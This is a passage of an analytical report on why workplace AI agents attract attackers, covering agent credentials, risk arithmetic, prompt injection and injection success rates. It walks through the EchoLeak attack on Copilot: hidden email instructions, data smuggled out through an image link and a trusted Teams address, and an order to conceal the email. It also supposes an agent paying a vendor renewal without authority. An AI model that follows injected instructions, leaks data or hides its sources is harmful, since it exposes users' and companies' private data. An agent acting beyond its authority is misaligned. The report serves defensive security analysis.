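# Workplace AI agents as high-value targets for attackers

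## How a workplace agent gets access to company systems

A workplace AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. The tools are mostly systems that employees already use, such as the mailbox, calendar, shared drive and customer database. To do useful work, the agent needs permission to read from those systems and often to change things in them. Many security professionals warn that this puts sensitive data and many permissions behind one identity, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to everything it can reach. Others answer that companies have run software accounts with too many permissions for decades, and that agents mostly inherit those old weaknesses. Both arguments depend on how agents get access, which is mostly through logins, tokens and permission screens.

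### Agents, chatbots and scripts

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to take actions. South wrote the white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. A chatbot with no connections to other systems only returns text, so an employee who wants help with a customer's complaint has to paste the complaint in and copy the answer out. An agent fetches the complaint from the mailbox, looks up the customer and saves a draft reply, and the model decides which of these steps to take and in what order. The same chat window that only returned text becomes an agent once someone connects it to a mailbox.

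The difference between an agent and conventional automation is easier to miss, since a script can also read mail and update records. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from OpenAI, which sells agents, uses a thought experiment to compare an employee, a fixed program and an agent doing the same invoice work. The company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoices will stall without it. The employee recognises that renewal is a new contract and asks a manager. The program stops because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the invoices and try to pay, and the payment system may let it, since the vendor and the amount are both within limits. This matters for access because a company can't tell from an agent's code, as it can from a script's, which permissions it will ever use.

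Instructions to an agent can also be vaguer than instructions to ordinary software. Clicking a button is an unambiguous order, as South points out, but an employee may forward an agent a long email thread with a line asking it to deal with the matter. The agent then has to work out what the employee wants and how much authority the request gives it.

### How many companies run them

The most direct recent figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 participants in 97 countries. It asked how far their organisations used agents in each of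 a list of business functions, and defined agents as systems, built on foundation models, that take real-world actions and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, so a sales agent is not the most typical case.

McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, based its figures on what respondents said about their employers. Official statistics are lower, even though they cover AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18% of US firms used AI in April 2026. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, and that 18% used large language models. Neither source counts agents separately.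 Workplace agents run on language models, so the British 18% would be a rough ceiling on agent use among firms of that size if managers knew about everything their staff had connected. They may not, since 55% of employees told the ONS that they use AI for work or education. The surveys also cover very different populations, and McKinsey's 40% is best read as a figure for very large companies.

### Setting up a sales assistant

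An imaginary manufacturer uses Microsoft 365 for mail, calendar, shared files and team chat. Its customer database comes from another vendor. The sales director wants an agent that prepares account managers for meetings, drafts follow-up mail and keeps customer records current. Dana is one of the account managers.

Approval should come first. The director makes the request, and an IT administrator, a security reviewer and the manager who owns the customer database approve it. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. The manufacturer also has to choose who runs the software. In this example, it buys a hosted product, so the vendor secures the service and keeps each customer's data separate. The manufacturer still decides who may use the assistant, what it may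 reach and which actions need a person's approval.

Next the administrator adds connectors, the links that let an agent read from or act in another system. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for presenting tools to a language model. A connector typically offers a menu of separate operations, such as searching mail, reading a message, creating a draft and sending it, and the administrator can switch some of them off. The assistant ends up with this:

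| System | Permitted | Withheld | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Search, read, create drafts | Send, delete, change forwarding rules | Dana's |
| Calendar | Read | Create or cancel meetings | Dana's |
| Shared files | Search, read | Edit, share outside the company | Dana's |
| Team chat | Read Dana's channels | Post as Dana | Dana's |
| Customer database | Read accounts, add notes | Bulk export, delete | Dana's; a service account for the weekly report |

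Whenever the assistant calls one of these systems, the system must check who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party is allowed to perform the requested action (authorization). South splits authentication into two parts because the system must confirm both that the software is the application it claims to be and that it is acting for a real employee.

Employees log in to the assistant through single sign-on. When Dana opens the assistant, her browser sends her to the company's identity provider, the central service that checks staff logins. It verifies her password and second factor and returns a signed statement of who she is, so the vendor never receives her password. This login alone does not let the assistant open her messages.

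That takes a further step, which usually follows a standard named OAuth. Dana presses a button to connect her mailbox, and a page at the identity provider lists the permissions she would be granting, which are to read her mail and to create drafts. She accepts. The identity provider sends the vendor's software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a credential that lets it use a service without the user's password. An added safeguard, PKCE, ties the code to the application that began the process, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it. An administrator can instead consent once for the whole sales team, though Dana may then never see the list of permissions. South favours this kind of central policy within a company, partly because people who face too many permission screens start to approve them by reflex.

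This gives the assistant delegated access, meaning it acts with Dana's permissions, within the limits of the consent. It cannot open the finance folder if Dana cannot, but if someone gave her access by mistake five years ago and the consent covers shared files, the assistant can open it too.

Delegated access suits work that an employee starts. But the sales director also wants a report on open deals posted in the team channel at six every Monday morning, when nobody has logged in. The administrator therefore creates a service account in the customer database, which belongs to software rather than a person. Security teams call such accounts and their credentials non-human identities. The service account isn't limited by any employee's permissions. The administrator has allowed it to read every customer account in the region, and everyone in the channel sees the report, including a contractor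 who has no right to open half of those customer accounts. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will read its output. That is awkward when members of a group have different rights, and South adds that, as of October 2025, no popular protocol supported agents shared by a group.

The "withheld" column in the table is an attempt to apply least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is tedious but clear to apply to a script, whereas an agent's tasks are loosely defined. "Prepare me for the meeting" might call for last year's contract or a colleague's notes, and an administrator who grants access in advance has to guess. Granting too much breaks the rule, while granting too little makes the agent ask Dana for permission several times a day, until Dana is again approving requests by reflex. South acknowledges this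 conflict between advance approval and least privilege. OpenAI's solution is to create a token for each task and exchange it for narrower, short-lived credentials, each good for one resource and one action. This is sound in principle, but it requires every connected system to support permissions that narrow.

### Where the tokens are and how long they last

Most access tokens work for whoever presents them, so their storage and lifetime matter about as much as their scope. In the hosted product, the vendor's servers store the tokens. If the company ran the agent on Dana's laptop instead, it would have to protect the tokens there itself. OpenAI recommends a credential manager, a protected store that releases a credential only for its intended use. It also advises companies to keep credentials out of the model's context, the text the model receives at each step, which prevents the model from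 repeating them. An MCP server that connects the assistant to the customer database also needs its own way to log in to the database. South found that developers often designed that link themselves because the protocol had not fully standardised it.

Access tokens are usually short-lived. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) gives a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes for Microsoft's identity service, 75 on average, and describes a reader's script that failed after about an hour because its token had expired. Microsoft states a lifetime of one hour for Office applications. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* limits its developers to one-hour tokens because, if a thief stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the session until the eight hours had run out. However, Microsoft issues tokens of up to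 28 hours to applications that support continuous access evaluation, which can notify a service mid-session that, for example, an administrator has disabled the account.

The assistant can keep its access for much longer than an hour, because the vendor's software receives a refresh token along with the access token. The refresh token is used only to obtain new tokens. By default, Microsoft makes it last 90 days (24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page), and each renewal provides a new refresh token as well as a new access token. An assistant that Dana uses every week can therefore keep its access for a long time without another login, until someone revokes it or a company rule forces her to sign in again. Administrators have to rely on such a rule to require more frequent logins, since Microsoft no longer lets them shorten the lifetime of refresh tokens through token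 policies.

Microsoft also ties each refresh token to a user and an application, not to one system. If the vendor has registered the assistant as a single application, one stored refresh token can be used to get access tokens for Dana's mail, calendar, files and chat, even though the administrator's screen shows these as four separate connectors.

Access should end when the need for it does. If Dana leaves, the personnel system can use an established standard to have the agent platform close her account. The Monday report's service account has no personnel record, so this process doesn't cover it. According to South, work to extend the standard to agents is experimental, so for now someone has to remember that the account exists and close it.

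### One request, from question to log

Dana tells a workplace agent, "Get me ready for tomorrow's ten o'clock and draft a note about their renewal." The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, assembles the context, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and Dana's request. It sends this context to the model, which another company may well host.

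The model cannot open a calendar itself, so it returns a structured request to search Dana's calendar for ten o'clock on Wednesday. The harness checks that the tool is on the permitted list, attaches the access token and sends the request to the calendar service. The service validates the token, confirms that it covers reading Dana's calendar and returns the entry, a meeting with a freight company. The harness adds the entry to the context and calls the model again. In later rounds, the model returns requests for the freight company's record in the customer database, the last fourteen messages from its buyer, a pricing file from the shared drive and a chat thread in which two colleagues discuss how far they would drop the price.

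By now the agent's context contains the company's private negotiating position, fourteen messages written by an outsider, and Dana's instruction, all as text. Nothing in the format reliably distinguishes instructions from material the agent is only meant to read. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in what an agent reads, exploits this.

The model writes a briefing and calls the tool that creates a draft email. Dana corrects a figure and sends the email herself. Her review covers only the outgoing message, not the earlier steps. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, noting that approving a reply does not undo what the agent has already read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. This limit matters for the blast radius, which is the harm an attacker who takes over an agent can still do despite the enforced controls.

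Each system logs this activity separately. South warns that services often record an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would record the user's own action. If the mail service does this, its log shows that Dana opened fourteen messages on Tuesday afternoon, and an investigator would have little except the speed of the reads to suggest that the assistant opened them. A token that names both Dana, who granted the authority, and the assistant, which acted on it, would fix this, and the common token format already has a field for the second name. OpenAI's minimum record is more detailed. It includes who started the task, which agent carried it out, which tool it called, where the result went, what approvals applied and what changed. Dana's request would produce one entry for each tool call, from the calendar search to the draft, all under the same task number.

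## Why gathered data and permissions attract attackers

Dana's sales assistant reads from five company systems, and anyone who knows Dana's email address can put text in front of it. Security professionals who describe agents as valuable targets rely on both facts, though they rarely spell out the whole argument. "Target-rich environment" is a convenient label for it, if a slightly inaccurate one, since the argument concerns one target with a great deal behind it. It has three premises:

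1. A workplace agent has access to several systems that attackers already want to get into.
2. The agent reads material from outsiders, so an attacker can reach it without logging in to anything.
3. Attackers put their effort where they expect the highest return.

Attackers will prefer a workplace AI agent with data and permissions from several systems to a target that gives access to only one, and the company will lose more when an attack succeeds.

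Workplace agents are commonly connected to several company systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual connections for common types of agent. A sales agent gets the customer database, email, the calendar, advertising platforms and social media. A finance agent gets the accounting system, banking interfaces, stored documents and email. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), an article on a Cisco report, describes assistants with links to ticketing systems, source code, chat and cloud dashboards. Access also tends to grow. More data makes agents more effective, so companies have an incentive to provide it, as the president of the identity-software firm Okta points out (Kelleher, in *What to do about unsecured AI agents*).

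The list from Nannini and colleagues also supports the premise about outsiders. A recruitment agent screens CVs, a finance agent extracts data from invoices, and a customer service agent answers anyone who writes in. Each agent has to read material from strangers to do its job, so a company can't prevent this without losing most of the agent's usefulness. The premise is much weaker for an agent that only searches an internal wiki.

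There is less evidence for the claim about attackers' preferences. The most relevant testimony comes from Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, in an interview that SoylentNews reposted from The Register in January 2026. Whitmore says intruders used to head for the domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, but her firm now sees less of that, and intruders go "straight to the internal LLM" and question it. She gives no counts, and her firm sells AI security. Her account supports both sides of the debate, since it suggests that attackers have long preferred the one system that gives access to the others, but also that companies lived with such targets well before they had agents. Many criminals also choose targets less carefully, sending the same message to thousands of companies and robbing whoever responds.

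### Who makes the argument

Etay Maor, chief security strategist at the network security firm Cato Networks, told Verdict that an agent with access to personal information is a "treasure trove". Speaking from a criminal's perspective, he said, "That's what I'm going to go after." Noelle Murata, chief operating officer of the cybersecurity firm Xcape, told Global Security Mag that broad access and autonomy turn agents into "high-value, non-human insider threats". SecureWorld's *The Rise of the Agentic Enterprise* calls any agent with authority to move data or change configurations a "high-value target".

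Most of these people work for firms that benefit if companies worry about agents. Cato Networks (2025) bought Aim Security, which sells protection for AI applications and agents, and said the purchase would help customers adopt agents securely. The commercial interest is clearer for the other two experts in Global Security Mag. Ryan McCurdy works for Liquibase, which sells software for controlling database changes, and he says companies must govern what agents can change. Kevin Surace runs TokenCore, which sells fingerprint authentication, and he wants a fingerprint to be required before any irreversible action.

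The vendors may still be right, and a reader can check the premises about access and outside material without trusting any of them. But hearing the claim from ten vendors is only slightly stronger evidence than hearing it from one.

Government agencies take a similar view. Their evidence is more independent because they have nothing to sell, though they probably lean towards caution, since people blame them for breaches and not for slow adoption. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, treats excessive privileges as a separate category of risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that a single failure of an agent with too many privileges could quickly become a serious incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

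Kelleher goes further than most, writing that the more access an agent has, the easier it is for attackers to infiltrate the company. This confuses an attacker's chance of getting in with how much the attacker gains once inside.

### An illustration with five systems

In this invented example, a company has five systems worth 100 units each. Each system has its own agent, and each agent has one entry point, a channel through which an attacker can reach it. Over some period, each entry point has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units for each agent and 10 units for all five.

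Now suppose that one agent has access to all five systems and an attacker can reach it through any of the five entry points. The agent stays safe only if every entry point stays secure, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The chance of compromise is therefore about 9.6%, and since any compromise exposes all 500 units, the expected loss is about 48 units.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise | Loss from one compromise | Expected loss |
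|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate agents, one entry point each at 2% | 9.6% | 100 | 10 |
| One combined agent, five entry points at 2% | 9.6% | 500 | 48 |
| One combined agent, one entry point at 2% | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| One combined agent, five entry points at 0.4% | 2% | 500 | 10 |

The chance of a break-in is 9.6% whether the company runs five separate agents or one combined agent with five entry points, so Kelleher's statement is not quite right. Extra access does not by itself make a break-in easier, though a new connector may also add an entry point. Combining the agents changes how much damage a break-in does.

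If the systems all sit behind a single entry point, the expected loss stays at 10, but the company loses either everything or nothing. The expected loss rises to 48 only when there are many entry points and each opens every system. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* recounts an example of this from the agencies' guidance. A procurement agent has wide access to financial systems and contracts. An attacker compromises it through a low-risk tool, then uses the agent's trusted identity to alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs look routine. A security team that considered only what the tool itself contained would have had little reason to protect it well.

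To bring the combined agent's expected loss back down to 10, the company must reduce the total chance of compromise to 2%. Solving 1 − (1 − q)⁵ = 0.02 gives q of about 0.4%, so each entry point must be about five times less likely to be breached. The required reduction grows with the number of systems. With ten systems and ten entry points at 2%, the combined agent's expected loss is about 183, compared with 20 for separate agents.

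The calculation so far has assumed that attackers try equally hard in both cases, but gathering can change which agents they target. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attacker gains whatever the company loses. An attempt on the combined agent then has an expected return of 0.02 × 500 = 10, compared with 2 for a separate agent. If an attempt costs the attacker 4 units of time and money, the attacker expects to gain 6 from the combined agent and lose 2 on a separate one, so an attacker who weighs expected gains would leave the separate agents alone. The combined agent may also attract repeated attempts, and ten independent attempts at 2% each have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

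This result depends heavily on the cost of 4 per attempt, which may be falling. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* claims that attackers' own AI agents reduce the cost of reconnaissance, which means finding out what a company runs and where it is weak. Splunk sells security monitoring, but the claim is plausible. If an attempt costs 1 unit instead of 4, attacking a small, separate agent also becomes worthwhile, with an expected gain of 1. The combined agent is still the better target, with an expected gain of 9.

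### Where the illustration fails

The calculation assumes that each agent is compromised independently, which may not be true of real agents. If the five separate agents all run under Dana's account, and breaking into any one of them gives an attacker credentials for the whole account, they amount to a single combined agent with an expected loss of 48.

If the five agents share a model or vendor, so that a single flaw opens either all of them or none, the expected loss stays at 10, because an average doesn't depend on whether the losses happen together. But the chance of losing everything rises from about one in 300 million to 2%. An attacker can also develop one attack and try it on all five agents with little extra effort. That attack now has a 2% chance of yielding 500 units, which makes it as attractive as an attack on the combined agent.

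The figure of 48 also assumes that attacks on the five entry points succeed or fail independently. One model reads everything that comes into the combined agent, so a hidden instruction that fails in an email may well fail in a calendar invitation too. If attacks on all five always succeed or fail together, the chance of compromise is 2%, not 9.6%, and the expected loss falls to 10. On these assumptions, 48 is the top of the range, and real agents probably lie somewhere between the two figures, because a stolen token and a malicious email exploit different weaknesses, whereas two malicious emails largely exploit the same one.

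A company may also defend one agent better than five. If nobody looks after the separate agents and the chance of compromise rises to 10% each, their expected loss is 50, slightly more than the combined agent's. John Scimone, Dell's chief security officer, makes the related claim in The Indian Express' *AI agents are not inherently malicious but can be relentless* that companies that build security in from the start can make agent deployments more secure than their older systems. Dell sells the infrastructure for such deployments, and Scimone offers no measurements.

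He could easily be right about logins and token storage, since one competent team can do that work properly once. His claim is harder to believe for text from outsiders. Vasilios Mavroudis, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Verdict that companies can mitigate prompt injection but will struggle to resolve it fully, though several defences together can be very hard to bypass. A fivefold improvement at every entry point is a demanding target for an agent whose job is to read strangers' mail.

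Adding up the systems' values is also crude. A thief who wants payment details gains almost nothing from Dana's calendar, and so would value the combined agent at much less than 500. A fraudster could value it at more than the sum, because he could use the customer's record, the contract and the chat about how far to drop the price together to write a very convincing false invoice.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the manufacturer was never choosing between one agent and five. Dana's own account reaches all five systems, and did before anyone installed the assistant.

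### The reply that agents inherit risk

The title of Cosgrove (2026), *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, states the opposing view. Adenike Cosgrove is the marketing chief of Mimecast, which sells email security and software for managing risky employee behaviour. TechRadar published her article two days after one by a strategist at Proofpoint, a competitor. That earlier article claimed that autonomy "creates a new kind of exposure" (Cooke, *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security*). Vendors can therefore have a commercial interest in either view, because they can sell a new product for a new risk or tell customers that the product they already own covers it.

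On one view, the attention paid to AI agents diverts money from correcting employees' permissions, a dull job that would do more good. An assistant uses an employee's access, so an attacker who takes over the employee's account gets the same mail, files and customer records without involving the agent. Much of that access was already excessive, because companies add permissions when people change roles and seldom remove them. If the assistant exposes the finance folder, the fault lies with whoever gave the employee access to it by mistake. Correcting that mistake protects the folder against the assistant, a thief with the employee's password and every other program the employee has connected, while a product that monitors the assistant protects the folder only against the assistant.

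ITWeb's *Businesses battle security gap amid AI-driven attacks*, which promotes human risk management software, says that agents pose risks much like those of employees, and that existing controls such as access rights and activity monitoring extend naturally to them. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* says that the ways AI browsers can fail extend patterns that security teams already understand. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* predicts that agents will worsen existing weaknesses in software supply chains, and an accompanying briefing pairs each current weakness with its "AI agent amplification". For example, human developers already install malicious packages disguised as legitimate ones, and coding agents may do the same.

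"Inherit" is used in two senses here, and only one supports the reply. Cosgrove means that agents inherit access from the people and companies that deploy them. When Mavroudis says that agentic AI "inherits many of its problems" from generative AI, he means weaknesses such as prompt injection, which come from the language model. Chatbots already had those weaknesses, but they are new for the manufacturer's customer database, which no one could previously attack by writing persuasive text. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that, according to the Five Eyes agencies, agents inherit many of the models' vulnerabilities and also bring greater complexity and new systemic risks.

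The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The summary of Cosgrove's own article says that agents "amplify existing risks through inherited access". ITWeb adds the condition that existing controls must work at machine speed, and Okta says the familiar patterns now move faster and with greater access. The supply-chain briefing Recorded Future (2026) even describes requests for a package that an attacker has published under a name a model invented, which human developers rarely make. Those who call the risks inherited mostly accept that agents increase them, but disagree with the other camp about whether the increase needs new controls or better use of old ones.

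The reply also applies only to delegated access, not to the service account behind the Monday report. That account is an old kind of weakness too, but here the company created the access for the agent.

### What an agent adds to existing access

Reco, which sells agent security, makes the boldest claim about what is new. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News, it says that an attacker who compromises an agent skips the whole kill chain, because the agent already has a map of the data, broad permissions and a normal reason to move data around. The kill chain is a model of intrusions that Lockheed Martin published in 2011. In Reco's version, an intruder has to get in, stay unnoticed, explore, move to valuable data, gain higher permissions where necessary and take the data out, and defenders can catch the intruder at each step.

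An attacker still has to compromise the agent and get the data out, and Dana's assistant cannot send mail. Someone with Dana's password would also start with her permissions, so a fair test of what the agent adds compares it with that stolen account. The two differ in search, memory, speed and entry points.

**Search.** A thief in Dana's account has to work out that the pricing file exists, what the company calls it and which chat thread explains it. The assistant does this for anyone who can question it, across all five systems. This matters because many employees don't fully use their access. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* puts the figure at 96%, without giving a source, and notes that an agent with the same permissions can test them continuously. Dana may never have noticed that she can open the finance folder, but a broad question to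 the assistant could bring up its contents on the thief's first day. Unskilled attackers gain the most, since a skilled one can write a script to search a mailbox. The assistant also adds less at the many companies that already run a search tool across their shared files.

**Memory.** Some agents keep notes between sessions. These notes can gather material from several systems in a place that none of those systems controls. If Dana loses access to a customer's file in March, a summary the assistant saved in February may still be there. Okta similarly warns that AI browsers can hold confidential data in memory beyond the reach of a company's compliance and data-loss controls. Unlike the others, this risk is optional. The manufacturer could switch memory off, and the assistant would still prepare Dana for her meetings, though less conveniently.

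An agent can read thousands of records in the time an employee reads ten. A thief with an employee's access token could run a program that reads just as fast, but that speed looks less unusual when a company uses agents. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware*, Gartner analyst Leigh McMullen gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to find files that nobody has touched for six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the local copies. Ransomware does the same things in the same order, and McMullen says that a company could not tell the two apart by behaviour. A burst of activity from an employee's account at midnight used to be a warning sign, but once the company has an agent that works at midnight, it may be routine work.

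**Entry points** are the largest addition. Suppose that Dana's account already reaches all 500 units and has a 2% chance of compromise, for an expected loss of 10. The company adds an assistant with the same access and one new, independent entry point, also at 2%. The chance that at least one of the two is compromised is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, and the expected loss doubles to about 20. With five new entry points, it reaches about 57. The expected loss has risen almost sixfold even though the assistant inherited all its permissions, as Cosgrove says, and made no additional files reachable.

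How much the actual risk rises depends on how new the attackers' ways in are. Strangers could always try to fool Dana by email. Her assistant reads the same email but has different weaknesses, and an attacker needs to fool only one of them. The assistant may ignore a fake delivery notice that Dana would click on, but follow instructions in white text on a white background that she would never see.

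## How attackers take over an agent or its credentials

An agent is compromised when an attacker can steer it or use its credentials. The most discussed method is hiding text in an email, which exploits a weakness of language models. Attackers can also use much older methods, such as impersonating an employee, stealing the agent's stored tokens or getting the company to install a malicious connector. An employee with bad intentions may already have the necessary access.

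### Prompt injection

To use prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and needs no password or malware. Microsoft (2025) says this text can be in web pages, emails, shared documents, data returned by tools, or even a plain text file. Microsoft calls the attack "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from a user's own attempts to trick a model.

The attack works because developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, which lets Dana give the sales assistant a task by describing it. Outside text is in the same context as Dana's request, so a sentence from the freight company's buyer can affect the result just as one from Dana can. Developers can put markers around the outside text and tell the model to obey nothing between them. This makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, but it may still do so because the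 markers are also just text.

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss says the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

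A company also can't delete everything in an email that looks like an instruction, because outside text is supposed to influence the agent. Dana wants the draft reply to reflect the buyer's request to "please quote for forty pallets this time", but doesn't want the assistant to supply the pricing file if the buyer asks for it. Both are polite requests from the same person, and they differ only in whether they serve Dana's purposes. Microsoft describes the risk as inherent in how current models work.

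What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can send messages might send phishing links to its user's colleagues, and these messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's own account. An agent that can run commands might run commands supplied by the attacker. The most widely reported result is data theft, which requires a way to read the data and a way to send it to the attacker.

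Many injections do no such damage. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies used them for marketing, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This shows that people outside laboratories use the technique, and that an injected instruction can outlast the session if the assistant saves it to memory.

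### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim's researchers found that they could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. The fullest account comes from Aim's own side, in Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker needed only the employee's email address, and the attack got past several defences in turn:

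1. The attacker wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot about some ordinary matter. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for relevant text and found the email, because the attacker had padded it with sections on likely topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each.
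3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address, formatted as the address of an image. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed an alternative way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, as browsers do. Microsoft's page allowed images only from a list of approved sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams address on that list, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the data inside.
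5. The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it.

Only part of this chain depends on a language model. The missed link format and the overly permissive Teams address are conventional web flaws. Without them, Copilot would still have followed the attacker's instructions, but the attack would have failed.

The attack is "zero-click" in the sense that no one has to open the email or click on anything in it. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, the employee first has to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, so an employee who never used Copilot would apparently have been safe.

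The attack could reach whatever was in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. This is less than everything the employee could open, and the attacker did not get a login or lasting control. The result is still serious because data can leak this way even from an assistant that, like Dana's, cannot send mail. The manufacturer's administrator withheld permission to send mail, but few people would think of displaying a picture as a permission to withhold. Willison (2025) classes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out.

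No one has reported a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers, and its advisory said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted them. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no exploitation, though it relies on Aim for this. The evidence therefore comes largely from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to check its records, and there is no particular reason to doubt its account.

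Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss called very slow. A first attempt in April 2025 left further problems, and Aim waited until June to publish. Similar flaws have appeared since. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes a document that could make Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, send an employee's local files to an outsider's account through Anthropic's file service. As with the Teams address, the data left through a service the product already trusted. In June 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory for another flaw that let outsiders extract information from Copilot.

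### How often injections succeed in tests

Some developers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July 2026 card for Anthropic's Opus 5. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The same card puts the 15-attempt rate at 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and at 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic competes with both developers, so its figures for their models should be checked independently, though bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

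How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker (one that changes its approach in response to the defence) succeeded against Opus 4.8, an earlier model, on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a web browser, where professional testers attacked the agent across 129 environments, the success rate without safeguards was about 31%.

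No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a remarkable improvement, though the comparison is loose because the zero describes the agent in Anthropic's own software and the 31% leaves out safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might try, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose at random, so their success rate could be higher. The same article cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

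Another VentureBeat article gives figures for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 4.6 has a better coding result than the newer Opus 4.8, but this may be because the tests differed, not because Opus 4.8 is weaker. The manufacturer could not get a rate for Dana's assistant from any of these cards, because the assistant's vendor chose its connectors and safeguards.

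### Why a low rate can mislead

An attacker can send a hundred emails with little more effort than one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts to 1%, a defender would need to reduce the rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

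In practice, attempts are not independent, and several of the published results show how far off the formula is. The table adds the rates for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column gives the formula's result for each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
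|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

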